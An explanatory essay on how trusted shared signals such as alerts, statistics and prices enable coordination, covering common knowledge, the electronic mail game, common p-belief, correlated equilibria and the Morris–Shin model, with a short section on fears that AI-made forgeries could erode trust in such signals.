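# Loss of trusted shared signals and the failure of societies to coordinate

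## What are trusted shared signals, and why might losing them matter?

A shared signal is a message or number that many people see, know others see, and use to decide what to do together. For example, when a county orders the residents of a valley to leave ahead of a wildfire, drivers set off because they expect the police to keep the road open, and the police open the inbound lane to outbound traffic because they expect the drivers to come. A hospital loads patients into ambulances because it expects another hospital, outside the danger zone, to have beds ready, and the second hospital clears those beds because it expects the patients. If any of them came to think the rest would ignore the order, ignoring it would start to seem sensible to them too.

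Emergency planners write these expectations down. *Planning Considerations* (2019), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guidance on evacuation, advises hospitals to arrange transfers with partner facilities beyond the danger zone, and local governments to choose routes along which towns can sell enough fuel. It warns that reversing traffic lanes can badly slow an evacuation if neighboring districts do not coordinate the change back to normal lanes. People outside the zone are expected to stay where they are and leave the roads clear. Evacuation orders during Hurricane Irma in 2017 covered a record 6.8 million Florida residents. Because evacuation traffic may cross state lines, the Federal Highway Administration counts "a unified voice providing information" as part of the coordination needed.

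### Coordination and common knowledge

An evacuation is a coordination problem, where each party's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2015) gives a simple example in which millions of people each want to join a march, but only if a million others march too. Two outcomes can sustain themselves, since everyone will stay at home if they expect the others to, and everyone will march if they expect that instead. People want the same thing in both cases but expect different things of each other.

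In a coordination problem, people are willing to do their part once they are confident that others will do theirs, so a believable announcement can be enough to get them to act. In a conflict of interest such as the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, so learning the other's plans gives neither a reason to cooperate.

That confidence takes more than each person knowing the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses the example of a class whose instructor will be late. If each student has already heard, the delay is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, but each may think that she alone does. Once a student mentions it aloud, the delay becomes common knowledge, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students already knew about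 the delay, so all they learn from the remark is what their classmates know.

Strict common knowledge requires infinitely many conditions, more than any mind can hold, and game theorists have worked out weaker versions that may fit real people better. People seem to take a shortcut to common knowledge by noticing that an event is public. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that an obvious event need not be public. Neighbours who each peer through a gap in the curtains at a vandal in the courtyard all see the vandal, but don't see each other watching. In one of their experiments, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who both notice a coffee spill. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that "he knows that she knows" could continue to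 any depth. When each guard saw the spill from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5% accepted this.

Publicity can change what people do even when the content stays the same. Chwe describes a trial that Eric Arias ran in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, with an audio soap opera against violence towards women. The soap opera had no significant effect on people's attitudes when they listened to it on a CD at home, but it did when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The group that shares a signal can be as small as a village or the area that one radio station serves. Gonzalez-Torres (2022), in *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms*, studied a health campaign on community radio during Guinea's Ebola epidemic because local broadcasts can turn health information into common knowledge within a community.

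### What the main kinds of signal do

Official statements give everyone the same information about what the state will do. If a government announces on Friday that schools will close on Monday, parents, employers and bus companies can all plan for the closure without consulting each other. Some official acts also establish who holds authority. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where the words of the ceremony matter less than everyone watching knowing that everyone else is watching. Between states, the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks, serve a similar purpose. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes them as requiring warnings to be escalated within a fixed time, so that governments have common knowledge of a threat while the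 facts are still uncertain.

A statement does little to settle a question if people cannot tell who is responsible for making it. In an independent review of the January 2025 wildfires, published by Los Angeles County (2025), McChrystal Group found that the county's rules on evacuation warnings and orders were outdated, contradictory and unclear about who should issue them.

Statistics give people a shared measure to use in contracts and policies. If a pension rises with the official inflation rate, the pensioner and the fund don't have to argue each year over how much prices went up. A central bank with an inflation target and a union negotiating wages can work from the same figure. The figure can be imperfect, but the parties have to accept it and expect each other to accept it. *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information* (Angeletos, Iovino and La'O, 2011) examines how the information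 in economic statistics, central-bank communications and news reports affects people's welfare.

Prices pass on scattered information about scarcity. When a flood closes a copper mine, the price of copper rises, and a builder on another continent switches to plastic pipe without hearing of the flood. No office has to gather the facts and send out instructions, a point the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous in the 1940s. Market prices are also public, so people use them to judge what others think. A fall in a bank's share price can alarm depositors who know nothing about the bank's loans, because they expect other depositors to have seen it.

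Alerts are short messages that ask everyone in an area to act at once, before there is much time to check them. They also have to reach people, which can be difficult. *Paradise Revisited* (Graham, 2026) recounts the fire that reached the Californian town of Paradise at 7:44 a.m. on November 8, 2018. From 7:57, county officials sent evacuation messages through a system that residents had to sign up for. Only about a third had done so, and up to 60% of the alerts to those people failed to connect. Neighbours knocked on doors, and police officers drove through the streets with loudspeakers. The fire killed 85 people in and around the town, most of them in their homes. The danger was real and the messages came from the proper authority, but most residents never received them and so could not decide whether to trust them.

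### Accuracy, trust, and trust in other people's trust

A signal can be accurate, people can trust it, and people can know that others trust it. Any one of these can be missing while the other two are present. For example, a town might be warned that the dam above it will burst by evening, when getting out depends on a bus company, the police and a hospital in the next town.

Suppose first that the engineers misread a gauge and the dam is sound. The warning is inaccurate, but everyone believes it and expects everyone else to believe it. The buses run, the police clear the road, and the town evacuates smoothly, although it didn't need to.

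Now suppose the dam is failing, but each resident privately thinks the warning is a hoax and assumes the neighbours believe it. The warning is accurate and everyone thinks others trust it, but nobody does. De Freitas and colleagues mention this pattern, pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone assumes that others hold a belief nobody holds, as one way large groups go wrong. Some residents may leave anyway because they fear being stranded once the buses have gone, but many will probably stay.

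In the last version, the dam is failing and every resident believes the warning, but each suspects that the others think it is fake. The bus company keeps its drivers at the depot because it expects the police to leave the road closed. The local hospital does not move its patients because it doubts that the next town is preparing beds. This third gap is the easiest to overlook because pollsters usually ask people whether they trust a source, and here every resident would say yes.

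### A false signal believed, a true signal doubted

These gaps lead to two different failures. In one, people believe a wrong or forged signal and act on it together. In the other, people fail to act together because they, or those they depend on, doubt a true signal. For example, a hospital that believes a flood warning still cannot evacuate its patients if its ambulance company doubts the warning.

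According to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025), a false signal reached nearly 10 million residents on January 9, 2025, when the county sent out an evacuation message about the Kenneth Fire that it had meant only for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and people in the West Hills area. Neither forgery nor AI was involved. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) attributes the error to software. The outline of the warning area never reached the national alert channel, and the county got no warning from the program that it was missing. Officials cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. In the meantime, FOX Weather's *City-wide emergency alert in Los Angeles sent in error to millions* (2025) reports, the city of Santa Monica announced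 that evacuations there had not changed, so two public authorities were contradicting each other during a real emergency.

People had good reason to believe the first alert, which came through the genuine channel while fires were burning, but less reason to believe the ones that followed. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) reported that some phones kept receiving "echo" alerts over the following days, although the national system held no active messages. The Long Beach Post's *Investigation targets LA County emergency alert system after repeated failures, false alarms* quotes a letter in which Garcia warned that unclear, misdirected and late messages can cause "alerting fatigue and erosion of public trust". People who have believed a few false signals may doubt the next true one.

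An obvious remedy for one failure can worsen the other, so it matters which one a measure is meant to prevent. Teaching people to be suspicious of messages protects them from forgeries but slows their response to real warnings. Urging them to obey official messages promptly speeds up that response but leaves them more exposed to forgeries. Only measures that help people tell true messages from false ones work against both failures.

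### The feared chain

Some researchers fear that AI could make such failures more frequent, and severe enough to turn a manageable emergency into a disaster. Their argument has four steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace pathways of this kind as far as human extinction, and stress that evidence for one step does not establish the others.

1. AI makes signals cheaper to fake or deny. A forger can produce an official's voice, a plausible statistical release or hundreds of reports that appear to confirm one another, with little money or skill. Because people know this, someone who dislikes a genuine recording can also wave it away as synthetic. Fact-checkers and peer reviewers, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues, work under limits of capacity and speed that do not match the output of AI systems.

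2. People stop relying on the signals, or on each other's reliance. No single use of AI has to do much damage for this to happen, since many small ones can add up. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible "verification crisis": AI systems report a story, other AI systems pick it up and spread it, and tracing a claim to an authoritative source no longer settles whether it is true. Even those who still trust the official source may hold back, because they doubt that others do.

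3. Institutions fail to act together. Hospitals, police forces, banks and ministries wait for confirmation, or act on different versions of events. As Sienicki and Sienicki put the danger, a society may keep its equipment and its experts and still lose the ability to bring them to where they are needed.

4. A crisis that institutions could have contained escapes them. An epidemic, a bank run or a military incident goes on growing during the hours or weeks that they spend working out what is true and who else believes it.

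## Why does coordination need common knowledge?

Every resident of the town below the dam could believe the warning and the evacuation could still fail, because each person doubted that the others believed it. Computer scientists and economists study this kind of failure through the coordinated attack problem, a story about two generals.

Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy city. If they attack together at dawn they will win, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy sometimes captures messengers in the valley between them. The first general sends a message to attack at dawn. He won't march unless he knows it arrived, so the second general sends back a confirmation. Now the second general has the same worry, because if the enemy captured his messenger, the first general will stay in camp. So the first general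 confirms the confirmation, but then he doesn't know whether that message arrived.

Sending more messages never solves this problem. Suppose some number of deliveries were enough to make attacking safe, and take the smallest such number, say ten. The general who sent the tenth message cannot tell whether it arrived. For all he knows, only nine got through, and nine are too few, so he stays in camp. Ten are therefore not enough either, and the same reasoning rules out any other number. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives this proof for two hikers who have split their camping gear and must agree, by unreliable text message, whether to turn back before a storm.

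Each delivered message adds a layer of knowledge. After the first, both generals know the plan. After the second, the first general also knows that the other knows it. But they never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many such layers. The proof assumes that neither general will accept any risk of attacking alone, a condition few commanders would insist on. A fairer test would quantify the risk and let the generals weigh it.

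### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein built such a test in 1989, replacing the messengers with computers that automatically confirm every e-mail. *Common Knowledge*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2017), presents a slightly later version that fits the generals well. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the eastern general can see which. The payoffs are as follows.

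| | Enemy strong | Enemy weak |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | −2 each | 1 each |
| Only one attacks | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both stay in camp | 0 each | 0 each |

If the enemy is weak, the eastern general's computer sends an e-mail to the western general's. Each computer replies to every e-mail it receives, but each e-mail has a small chance, e, of getting lost. Suppose that e is 0.01. Eventually an e-mail is lost and the exchange stops. Each general then sees how many e-mails their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

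A western general who has received nothing is almost sure that the enemy is strong. He would receive nothing if the enemy were strong, but if the enemy were weak, he would receive nothing only if the first e-mail had been lost. He puts the chance of a strong enemy at 1/(1 + e), about 0.99, and stays in camp.

Now take an eastern general whose computer sent one e-mail and got no reply. She knows that the enemy is weak. Either her e-mail vanished, which has probability e, or it arrived and the reply vanished, which has probability (1 − e)e. The second figure is slightly smaller because her e-mail had to arrive first. The chance that her own e-mail vanished is therefore

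e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e),

which comes to 0.5025. If it vanished, the western general has heard nothing and stays in camp. Even if he would certainly attack otherwise, her expected payoff from attacking is 0.4975 × 1 + 0.5025 × (−2), or about −0.51. Staying in camp pays 0, so she stays, although she can see that the enemy is weak.

A western general who received that first e-mail, replied, and heard nothing more also knows that the enemy is weak, but he has the same two explanations for the silence, with the same odds. If his reply was lost, the eastern general is in the position just described and stays in camp, so he stays too. That gives her a reason to stay after two e-mails, which gives him a reason to stay after two, and so on. Both generals therefore stay in camp even after their computers have exchanged hundreds of confirmations, just as they would if they had exchanged none.

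The result holds only if the penalty is roughly as large as the prize, or larger. If the penalty for a failed attack were 0.5 instead of 2, the eastern general could expect a payoff of up to about 0.25 from attacking after one unanswered e-mail, and the argument would fail at that step. The conclusion is hard to accept even with the larger penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rubinstein himself found it counterintuitive, since one would expect a player who has seen, say, 17 messages to attack.

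### What a public event adds

If both generals could see a single beacon, and each could see that the other saw it, one flash would do what no number of messengers could. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in his book *Convention* (1969). Take a flood siren in a small town. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Lewis, the siren makes the flood common knowledge if it meets these conditions:

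- Everyone has reason to believe that the siren is sounding.
- The sounding siren gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it is sounding.
- The sounding siren gives everyone reason to believe that a flood is coming.

The townspeople must also know that they reason alike, so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions she does. Ann hears the siren and concludes that a flood is coming and that Ben hears it too. Since Ben reasons as she does, she can conclude that he expects a flood and has reason to think she expects one. She could keep adding layers of this kind, but she doesn't have to. Lewis treated the layers as reasons available to people, who need not actually think them through.

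That makes the need for infinitely many beliefs less of an obstacle than it looks. One simple belief can supply all the others. As Lederman points out, anyone who believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus also believes that nobody has seen him exactly once, exactly twice, and so on for every number.

Lewis's conditions can be met even when there is no flood. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because what people share may be false. A forged alert that sounds on every phone in town can meet all the conditions, and people will then act together on a false signal. When people doubt a true signal, one of the conditions has failed. If the siren has often sounded by mistake, it no longer gives people much reason to expect a flood. If Ann trusts the siren but suspects that Ben does not, she still expects the flood but no longer has a reason to count on Ben.

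Michael Chwe applied the idea to ceremonies and mass media in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *Beyond unison* (2026), a paper on joint music-making, summarizes him as arguing that public rituals serve to generate common knowledge, and that private information, however accurate, cannot do the same. Broadcasting works similarly. De Freitas and colleagues, drawing on Chwe, give the example of a prominent advertisement for a new technical standard. Each viewer can be confident that others have seen it too, which matters because few people want to buy equipment that works with nobody else's.

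Chwe also built a model of how news travels among friends, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Four people, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, would each join a revolt if at least three people took part, themselves included. Each knows only whether their own friends are willing. In the first arrangement, the friendships form a square, with Ann and Cal each friends with both Ben and Dee. Everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves, yet nobody revolts. Ann doesn't know whether Cal is willing. If Cal weren't, Ben would need Dee to join, but Ben doesn't know whether Dee is willing. Ann therefore can't count on Ben, and the same reasoning keeps the others from joining.

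If Ann is friends with Cal instead of Dee, there are still four friendships, but Ann, Ben and Cal all know each other, and those three revolt. Each knows that the other two are willing, and knows that they know it.

In this model, news spreads across a society faster through acquaintances than through close friends. A person's close friends tend to know each other, so they build common knowledge sooner within their own circle. A warning that people forward from phone to phone could therefore reach a whole town and still leave each resident unsure who else has received it.

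### How people behave in experiments

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested whether people respond differently to a public announcement than to private news of the same fact. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together.

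The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one of the stories, in which the participant is a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns for a butcher who may or may not be making hot dogs. The researchers varied how news of the day's hot dog price reached the two. In the private condition, a messenger told the price to the baker, who could not tell whether the butcher knew it. In two shared conditions, the messenger also passed on something about who knew what. In one of these, the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but did not know that the baker knew that he knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

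Only about 10% of participants tried to coordinate when they had private knowledge alone. Just under half tried when they had shared knowledge, and more people tried when the information came by loudspeaker than when it came by messenger. Publicity helps, as Lewis and Chwe would expect. But De Freitas and colleagues note that, on the strict theory, taking the chance in games of this type is rational only with common knowledge, and nearly half of the participants took it with only shared knowledge.

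De Freitas and colleagues also caution that such results don't show what people are thinking. A public event might directly trigger an urge to coordinate, without any thought about other minds. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon without having beliefs about other corals. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments with the security guards and the spilt coffee partly address this concern, since participants inferred many layers of belief from a public event.

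Bolander and colleagues examined how much shared knowledge people treat as enough to coordinate. Their 802 participants played pairs of colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows about the ten-minute gap but sees only her own arrival time. Both would like to meet for coffee in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office, and it is costly for one to go to the canteen while the other goes to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't be sure of meeting her colleague, who may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and face that uncertainty. The same doubt extends to every earlier arrival time, as it did to each further e-mail between the generals. The only strategy that never leaves a pair in different places is for both to go to the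 office every time.

Almost nobody followed the strategy of always going to the office. In the main experiment, with 680 people recruited online, a pair who did so with full confidence would each have kept $9.80 of a $10 bonus. The average player kept $2.36, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. Afterwards the researchers asked what arrival time would make it safe to go to the canteen. No such time exists, but fewer than 4% of participants said so, and about three quarters of the answers fell between 8:30 and 8:50. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% thought it was common knowledge that both colleagues were early enough, though some may have understood the phrase in its everyday sense.

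The losses came mostly near the cutoff. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 80% of the time, while nearly half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 missed each other. People who treat a few layers of shared knowledge as common knowledge can thus coordinate well when the facts are clear but fail when the situation is borderline. Many emergencies are borderline, such as a river that may or may not overflow its banks by evening.

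### Does common knowledge ever occur?

If people coordinate on so little, strict common knowledge may matter less than the theory suggests. It may not even exist in practice, because anyone with the slightest doubt about whether the others heard an announcement lacks it, and there may always be someone who was asleep or out of range.

Uncertain timing is enough to prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) discusses a paradox that Moses and Joseph Halpern published in 1990. When something is common knowledge, everyone involved knows that it is, so they must all come to know it at the same instant. Suppose a message takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and the recipient cannot tell when it was sent. After two seconds, the sender knows that the recipient has it. But if it has only just arrived, the recipient may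 think it took one second, in which case the sender would still be unsure. Another second removes that doubt but leaves a further one, about whether the recipient knows that the first is gone. By this reasoning, nothing people say in a video call becomes common knowledge, because the delay fluctuates slightly. Even two people shaking hands on a deal cannot make it common knowledge, because their nerves take slightly uncertain times to carry what their eyes see.

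The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a separate argument by Lederman, based on perception. Alice and Bob are looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Because eyesight is inexact, Alice cannot rule out that the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob could not rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to her, and so on down to 100 cm. They therefore have no common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though it plainly is. Immerman (2021) replies that people often rule out a range of values beforehand. For example, if both knew that thieves had taken every mast between 100 and 300 cm, the reasoning could not proceed step by step from 300 cm down to 100 cm. If he is right that such gaps are common, Lederman's conclusion is too sweeping.

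Writers also disagree about what makes an event feel public. Lederman calls this openness "public information". Two diners have it, for example, when a loud quarrel breaks out at the next table and they catch each other's eye. Most writers assume that ideal reasoners with public information would have common knowledge. In one argument for this link, a professor offers her students $10 each if they all write down the same US state. If she mentions aloud that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write Maine. If she whispers it to each of them separately, they may not, even if she also whispers that she has told everyone, or that she has told everyone that she has told everyone. No finite number of whispers seems to make up for the open remark, so many philosophers conclude that openness requires the infinite series, in which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so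 on.

Lederman doubts that this follows. The whispers are peculiar and hard to follow. In experiments he cites, people remembered statements with six nested attitudes essentially no better than chance. The students may fail to coordinate because they are confused, or expect their classmates to be, rather than because they lack a layer of knowledge.

He takes a similar view of the electronic mail game. He suggests that if a theory implies that sensible people cannot act after exchanging 17 messages, its assumptions may be wrong. The game assumes that the exchange has no fixed limit, but everyday exchanges always stop somewhere, and Rubinstein showed that attacking together can be rational if the e-mails must stop at a number set in advance. The game also assumes that the generals have common certainty of each other's rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lederman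 later showed that they can coordinate after finitely many messages if one of them thinks it likely enough that the other would attack even against his own interest.

These are good reasons to doubt that coordination needs certainty at every layer, but they don't show that people can coordinate without publicity, which clearly helped the bakers. A useful theory has to explain why a loudspeaker can help so much even though it doesn't create common knowledge in the strict sense.

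### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered such a theory in 1989, replacing knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. It is common p-belief in a town that a flood is coming if everyone believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Their formal definition is closer to Lewis's siren. It requires an event that, whenever it happens, leads everyone to believe with probability at least p both that it has happened and that a flood is coming. Lederman notes that the two versions can differ when p is below 1, but the event version is easier to check.

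How high p must be depends on the stakes. A general who knows that the enemy is weak gains 1 from a joint attack and loses 2 from a lone one. He should attack if he puts the chance that the other will attack at two thirds or more, because at two thirds his expected gain (2/3 × 1) equals his expected loss (1/3 × 2). In the electronic mail game he cannot become that confident. His decision depends on whether his own last e-mail arrived, and he puts the chance of that at 0.4975 however many layers of knowledge the earlier e-mails have added.

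With the automatic replies switched off, the eastern general sends a single e-mail when the enemy is weak and then attacks. She is 99% sure that it arrived, and if it did, the western general knows that the enemy is weak and expects her to attack. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2), or 0.97, and his is 1, so neither would do better by staying in camp. One unconfirmed e-mail gives them common 0.99-belief that the enemy is weak, while hundreds of confirmed ones leave them with common p-belief only for values of p below one half. Each general now has good reason to follow a plan of joint attack, though they could also both stick to never attacking.

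This also explains why the loudspeaker helps people coordinate. Everyone in earshot can be nearly sure that everyone else heard it, and nearly sure that the others are nearly sure. According to the formal work summarised in *Beyond unison*, common p-belief with p close to 1 supports roughly the same behaviour as common knowledge.

Gonczarowski and Moses instead deal with the problem of timing by dropping the requirement that people come to know something at the same instant. They consider what the sender knows when she sends a message and what the recipient knows when he receives it. Suppose a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes between seven and eight hours. By their definition, the note it carries is common knowledge between the sender when she releases the pigeon and the recipient when it lands.

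In their own story of two generals, an emissary leaves around noon with news that conditions are right for an attack at sundown. He is certain to arrive, but the trip may take between one and two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Each needs an hour to prepare. One can safely start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the other when he arrives. If a mistake would bring an infinite loss, the generals can attack together only when they have common knowledge in this revised sense. If the loss would be finite, the requirement is instead common p-belief, relaxed in the same way.

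The revised definition does not help in the electronic mail game, where messages may never arrive. People can still act together on a public warning that reaches some of them a few minutes late, provided that everyone gets it in time and can count on the others getting it. Acting together is much harder if they think the warning may not have reached the others, or that the others may have dismissed it.

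A society can therefore coordinate without certainty, as long as enough people believe its signals and can see that others believe them too, so that each can count on the rest. How widespread and visible that belief must be depends on what a person or institution would lose by acting alone. A bus company that risks only an afternoon's fuel can send its drivers out when it is modestly confident that the police will open the road. A hospital that has to take patients off ventilators needs to be almost sure that the ambulances are coming.

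## What happens to coordination as a signal becomes less reliable?

If a hospital needs to be almost sure that its ambulance crews will act with it, an alert that both have good reason to trust can provide that assurance. Each false alert weakens it. Simple games can show how much trust the hospital and crews can lose before they stop acting together, and how much damage a trusted signal can do when it is wrong.

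### What a signal is worth

Suppose a fire brigade and an ambulance service have to set up at the same site, either north or south of a large fire, and their radios have failed. The northern site suits the brigade better, and the southern one suits the ambulances. The table gives the brigade's payoff first.

| | Ambulances go north | Ambulances go south |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade goes north | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
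| Brigade goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each wants to go to its own favourite site but worries that the other will do the same. The only equilibrium that treats the two alike is for each to choose at random, going to its favourite three times in four. The brigade then expects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from going north and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from going south, so it has no reason to change its odds, and the same holds for the ambulances. They meet only three times in eight.

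Now suppose that, just before the radios failed, both heard a dispatcher toss a coin, with heads for north and tails for south. If both follow the coin, they always meet, and each averages 2. Neither gains by ignoring it. When the coin comes up heads, the ambulance crews would rather meet in the south, but they expect the brigade to go north, so they would get 0 instead of 1 by going south.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a stable pattern in which players follow a signal because each gains by following it if the others do. The economist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. In the same way, a driver stops at a red light because she expects the cross traffic to go on green. The coin contains no information about the fire, so it is worth 1.25 to each side only because both heard the result and expect each other to act on it.

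If that expectation weakens, the coin can become useless even though it is still fair. Suppose the coin comes up heads and the ambulance service thinks the brigade will follow it with probability q. Going north is worth q on average to the service, and going south is worth 3(1 − q), so it should go north only if q is at least 3/4. Below that, the service has reason to follow the coin only when the coin picks south, which it prefers.

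In *Coordination via correlation* (2016), Duffy, Lai and Lim tested this game on 214 students in Hong Kong, with payoffs of 9 and 3 instead of 3 and 1. In some sessions, a computer announced X or Y at random to both players before each of the 60 rounds. The instructions never suggested following the announcement. Among players who changed partners at random, pairs matched 91.1% of the time with these announcements and 54.8% without any.

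When the computer announced @ or # instead, the rate was 58.0%, not significantly better than with no announcement. The symbols had no obvious link to either action, so each group had to develop its own convention. One of the nine groups matched in all of the last ten rounds, and another in only a third of them. To coordinate using a signal, people therefore have to agree on what it means as well as see it.

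Players who kept the same partner throughout matched 86.9% of the time without any signal, often by taking turns getting the better payoff. The announcements made no significant difference to them. A shared history can replace a shared signal, at least for two parties who keep facing the same choice.

### How steady decay can produce a sudden stop

Unlike a coin toss, an alert can be wrong about whether there is a fire. Suppose a bus company and a police force receive an evacuation alert. Each gains 10 from acting if the emergency is real and the other acts too. Otherwise, each loses 15 from acting, because the buses have gone out for nothing or reached a closed road. Waiting yields 0.

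Let t be the probability that an agency gives to the alert being true, and q the probability that it gives to the other agency acting. If it treats the two as independent, the chance that acting succeeds is t × q, and its expected payoff is

10tq − 15(1 − tq) = 25tq − 15.

An agency should act only if tq, its trust in the alert multiplied by the chance it gives the other agency of acting, is at least 0.6. If its trust is 0.8 and it is sure the other agency will act, it acts and expects to gain 5. If it gives the other agency only a 0.7 chance of acting, tq falls to 0.56 and it would expect to lose 1 by acting, so it waits. It waits even though it still thinks that the emergency is probably real and that the other agency will probably act.

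Now suppose both agencies judge each new alert by the share of past alerts that were true. They start with nine true alerts on record, and then false ones arrive.

| False alerts so far | Trust in the next alert | How sure each must be of the other | Expected payoff if both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
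| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.56 | Cannot be sure enough | −0.9 |

If the agencies are certain of each other, they can still turn out together after six false alerts, which bring trust down to exactly 0.6, but the seventh ends joint action. Someone counting only the buses sent out would see a perfect response until then, even though the margin for doubt (third column) shrinks throughout.

Coordination can collapse sooner if one agency doubts that the other will act. After five false alerts, each agency must be 93% sure that the other will still respond. Suppose that the police have counted five but think there is a 10% chance that the bus company counted an ambiguous case differently and has already given up. The police should then wait, because they are only 90% sure that the bus company will respond. If the bus company realises that the police may reason this way, it has a reason to wait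 too, much as doubts about doubts kept the generals in camp in the electronic mail game.

Restoring trust may not be enough to restart joint action. After the seventh false alert, two more true alerts would bring trust back to 0.61. But if each agency has come to expect the other not to act, neither has a reason to act first, because an agency that acts alone loses 15 even when the alert is true.

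Two of the assumptions make the agencies stop earlier than real ones might. The first is that the other agency is equally likely to act whether or not the alert is true. In practice it may have its own lookouts and be more likely to act when the danger is real. With 0.8 trust and a 0.7 chance that the other agency acts, a response could succeed up to 70% of the time if the other agency acted only in real emergencies, which would be enough to justify responding.

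The example also assumes that agencies lose nothing by waiting through a real emergency. If they lost 10, agencies sure of each other would keep acting until trust fell below about 0.43, and joint action would end at the thirteenth false alert instead of the seventh. With a larger loss from waiting, joint action would still break down, but after more false alerts.

### When people lean too heavily on a public signal

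The agencies could only act or wait, but many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how many beds to clear or how much inflation to allow for in a wage deal. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models decisions of this kind. In the model, everyone wants to choose a number close to both the truth and the numbers that others choose. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal.

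Suppose the model's participants are hospitals deciding how many beds to clear before a flood. The official forecast implies 160, and one hospital's own estimate is 100. If the two sources are equally accurate, the hospital's best guess of the true need is 130, halfway between them. The other hospitals have also seen the official forecast, and their own estimates should average about 130, so the hospital expects their best guesses to average 145. It expects them, in turn, to predict an average guess of 152.5. Each further round of predicting others' predictions brings the number closer to 160.

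The hospital's final choice depends on how much it wants to match the others. Morris and Shin showed that everyone gives the public signal a weight of

a / (a + b(1 − r)),

where a is the precision of the public signal, b is the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match others. Precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's errors, so it is higher for a more accurate signal. With a = b = 1 and r = 0, the weight is 0.5. With r = 0.8 it is 0.83, and the hospital clears 150 beds.

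If the true need is 100 beds, the forecast is 60 too high. Hospitals whose own estimates average 100 would clear 30 too many beds if they weighed the two sources by accuracy alone. Because they also want to match each other, they clear 50 too many. A trusted but false signal therefore does more damage than its accuracy alone would suggest, even though every hospital behaves rationally.

Morris and Shin give examples of officials who worried about this kind of overreaction. Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones seemed to make financial markets too volatile. In Britain, some observers blamed flawed earnings statistics for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. Morris and Shin also warn that people who rely on public information have less reason to pay for their own, which would leave fewer independent checks on the official figure.

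The formula also shows what happens as a public signal gets worse. In the table, b = 1 and r = 0.8 throughout, and everyone knows how accurate the public signal is. The last column gives the average squared distance between people's choices and the truth, so lower is better.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight that people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
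| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.24 |
| No public signal | 0 | 1.00 |

Once the public signal's precision falls below 0.6, people would get closer to the truth without it. They keep using it because they expect others to. The harm shrinks only when the signal is nearly worthless and people rely on it much less.

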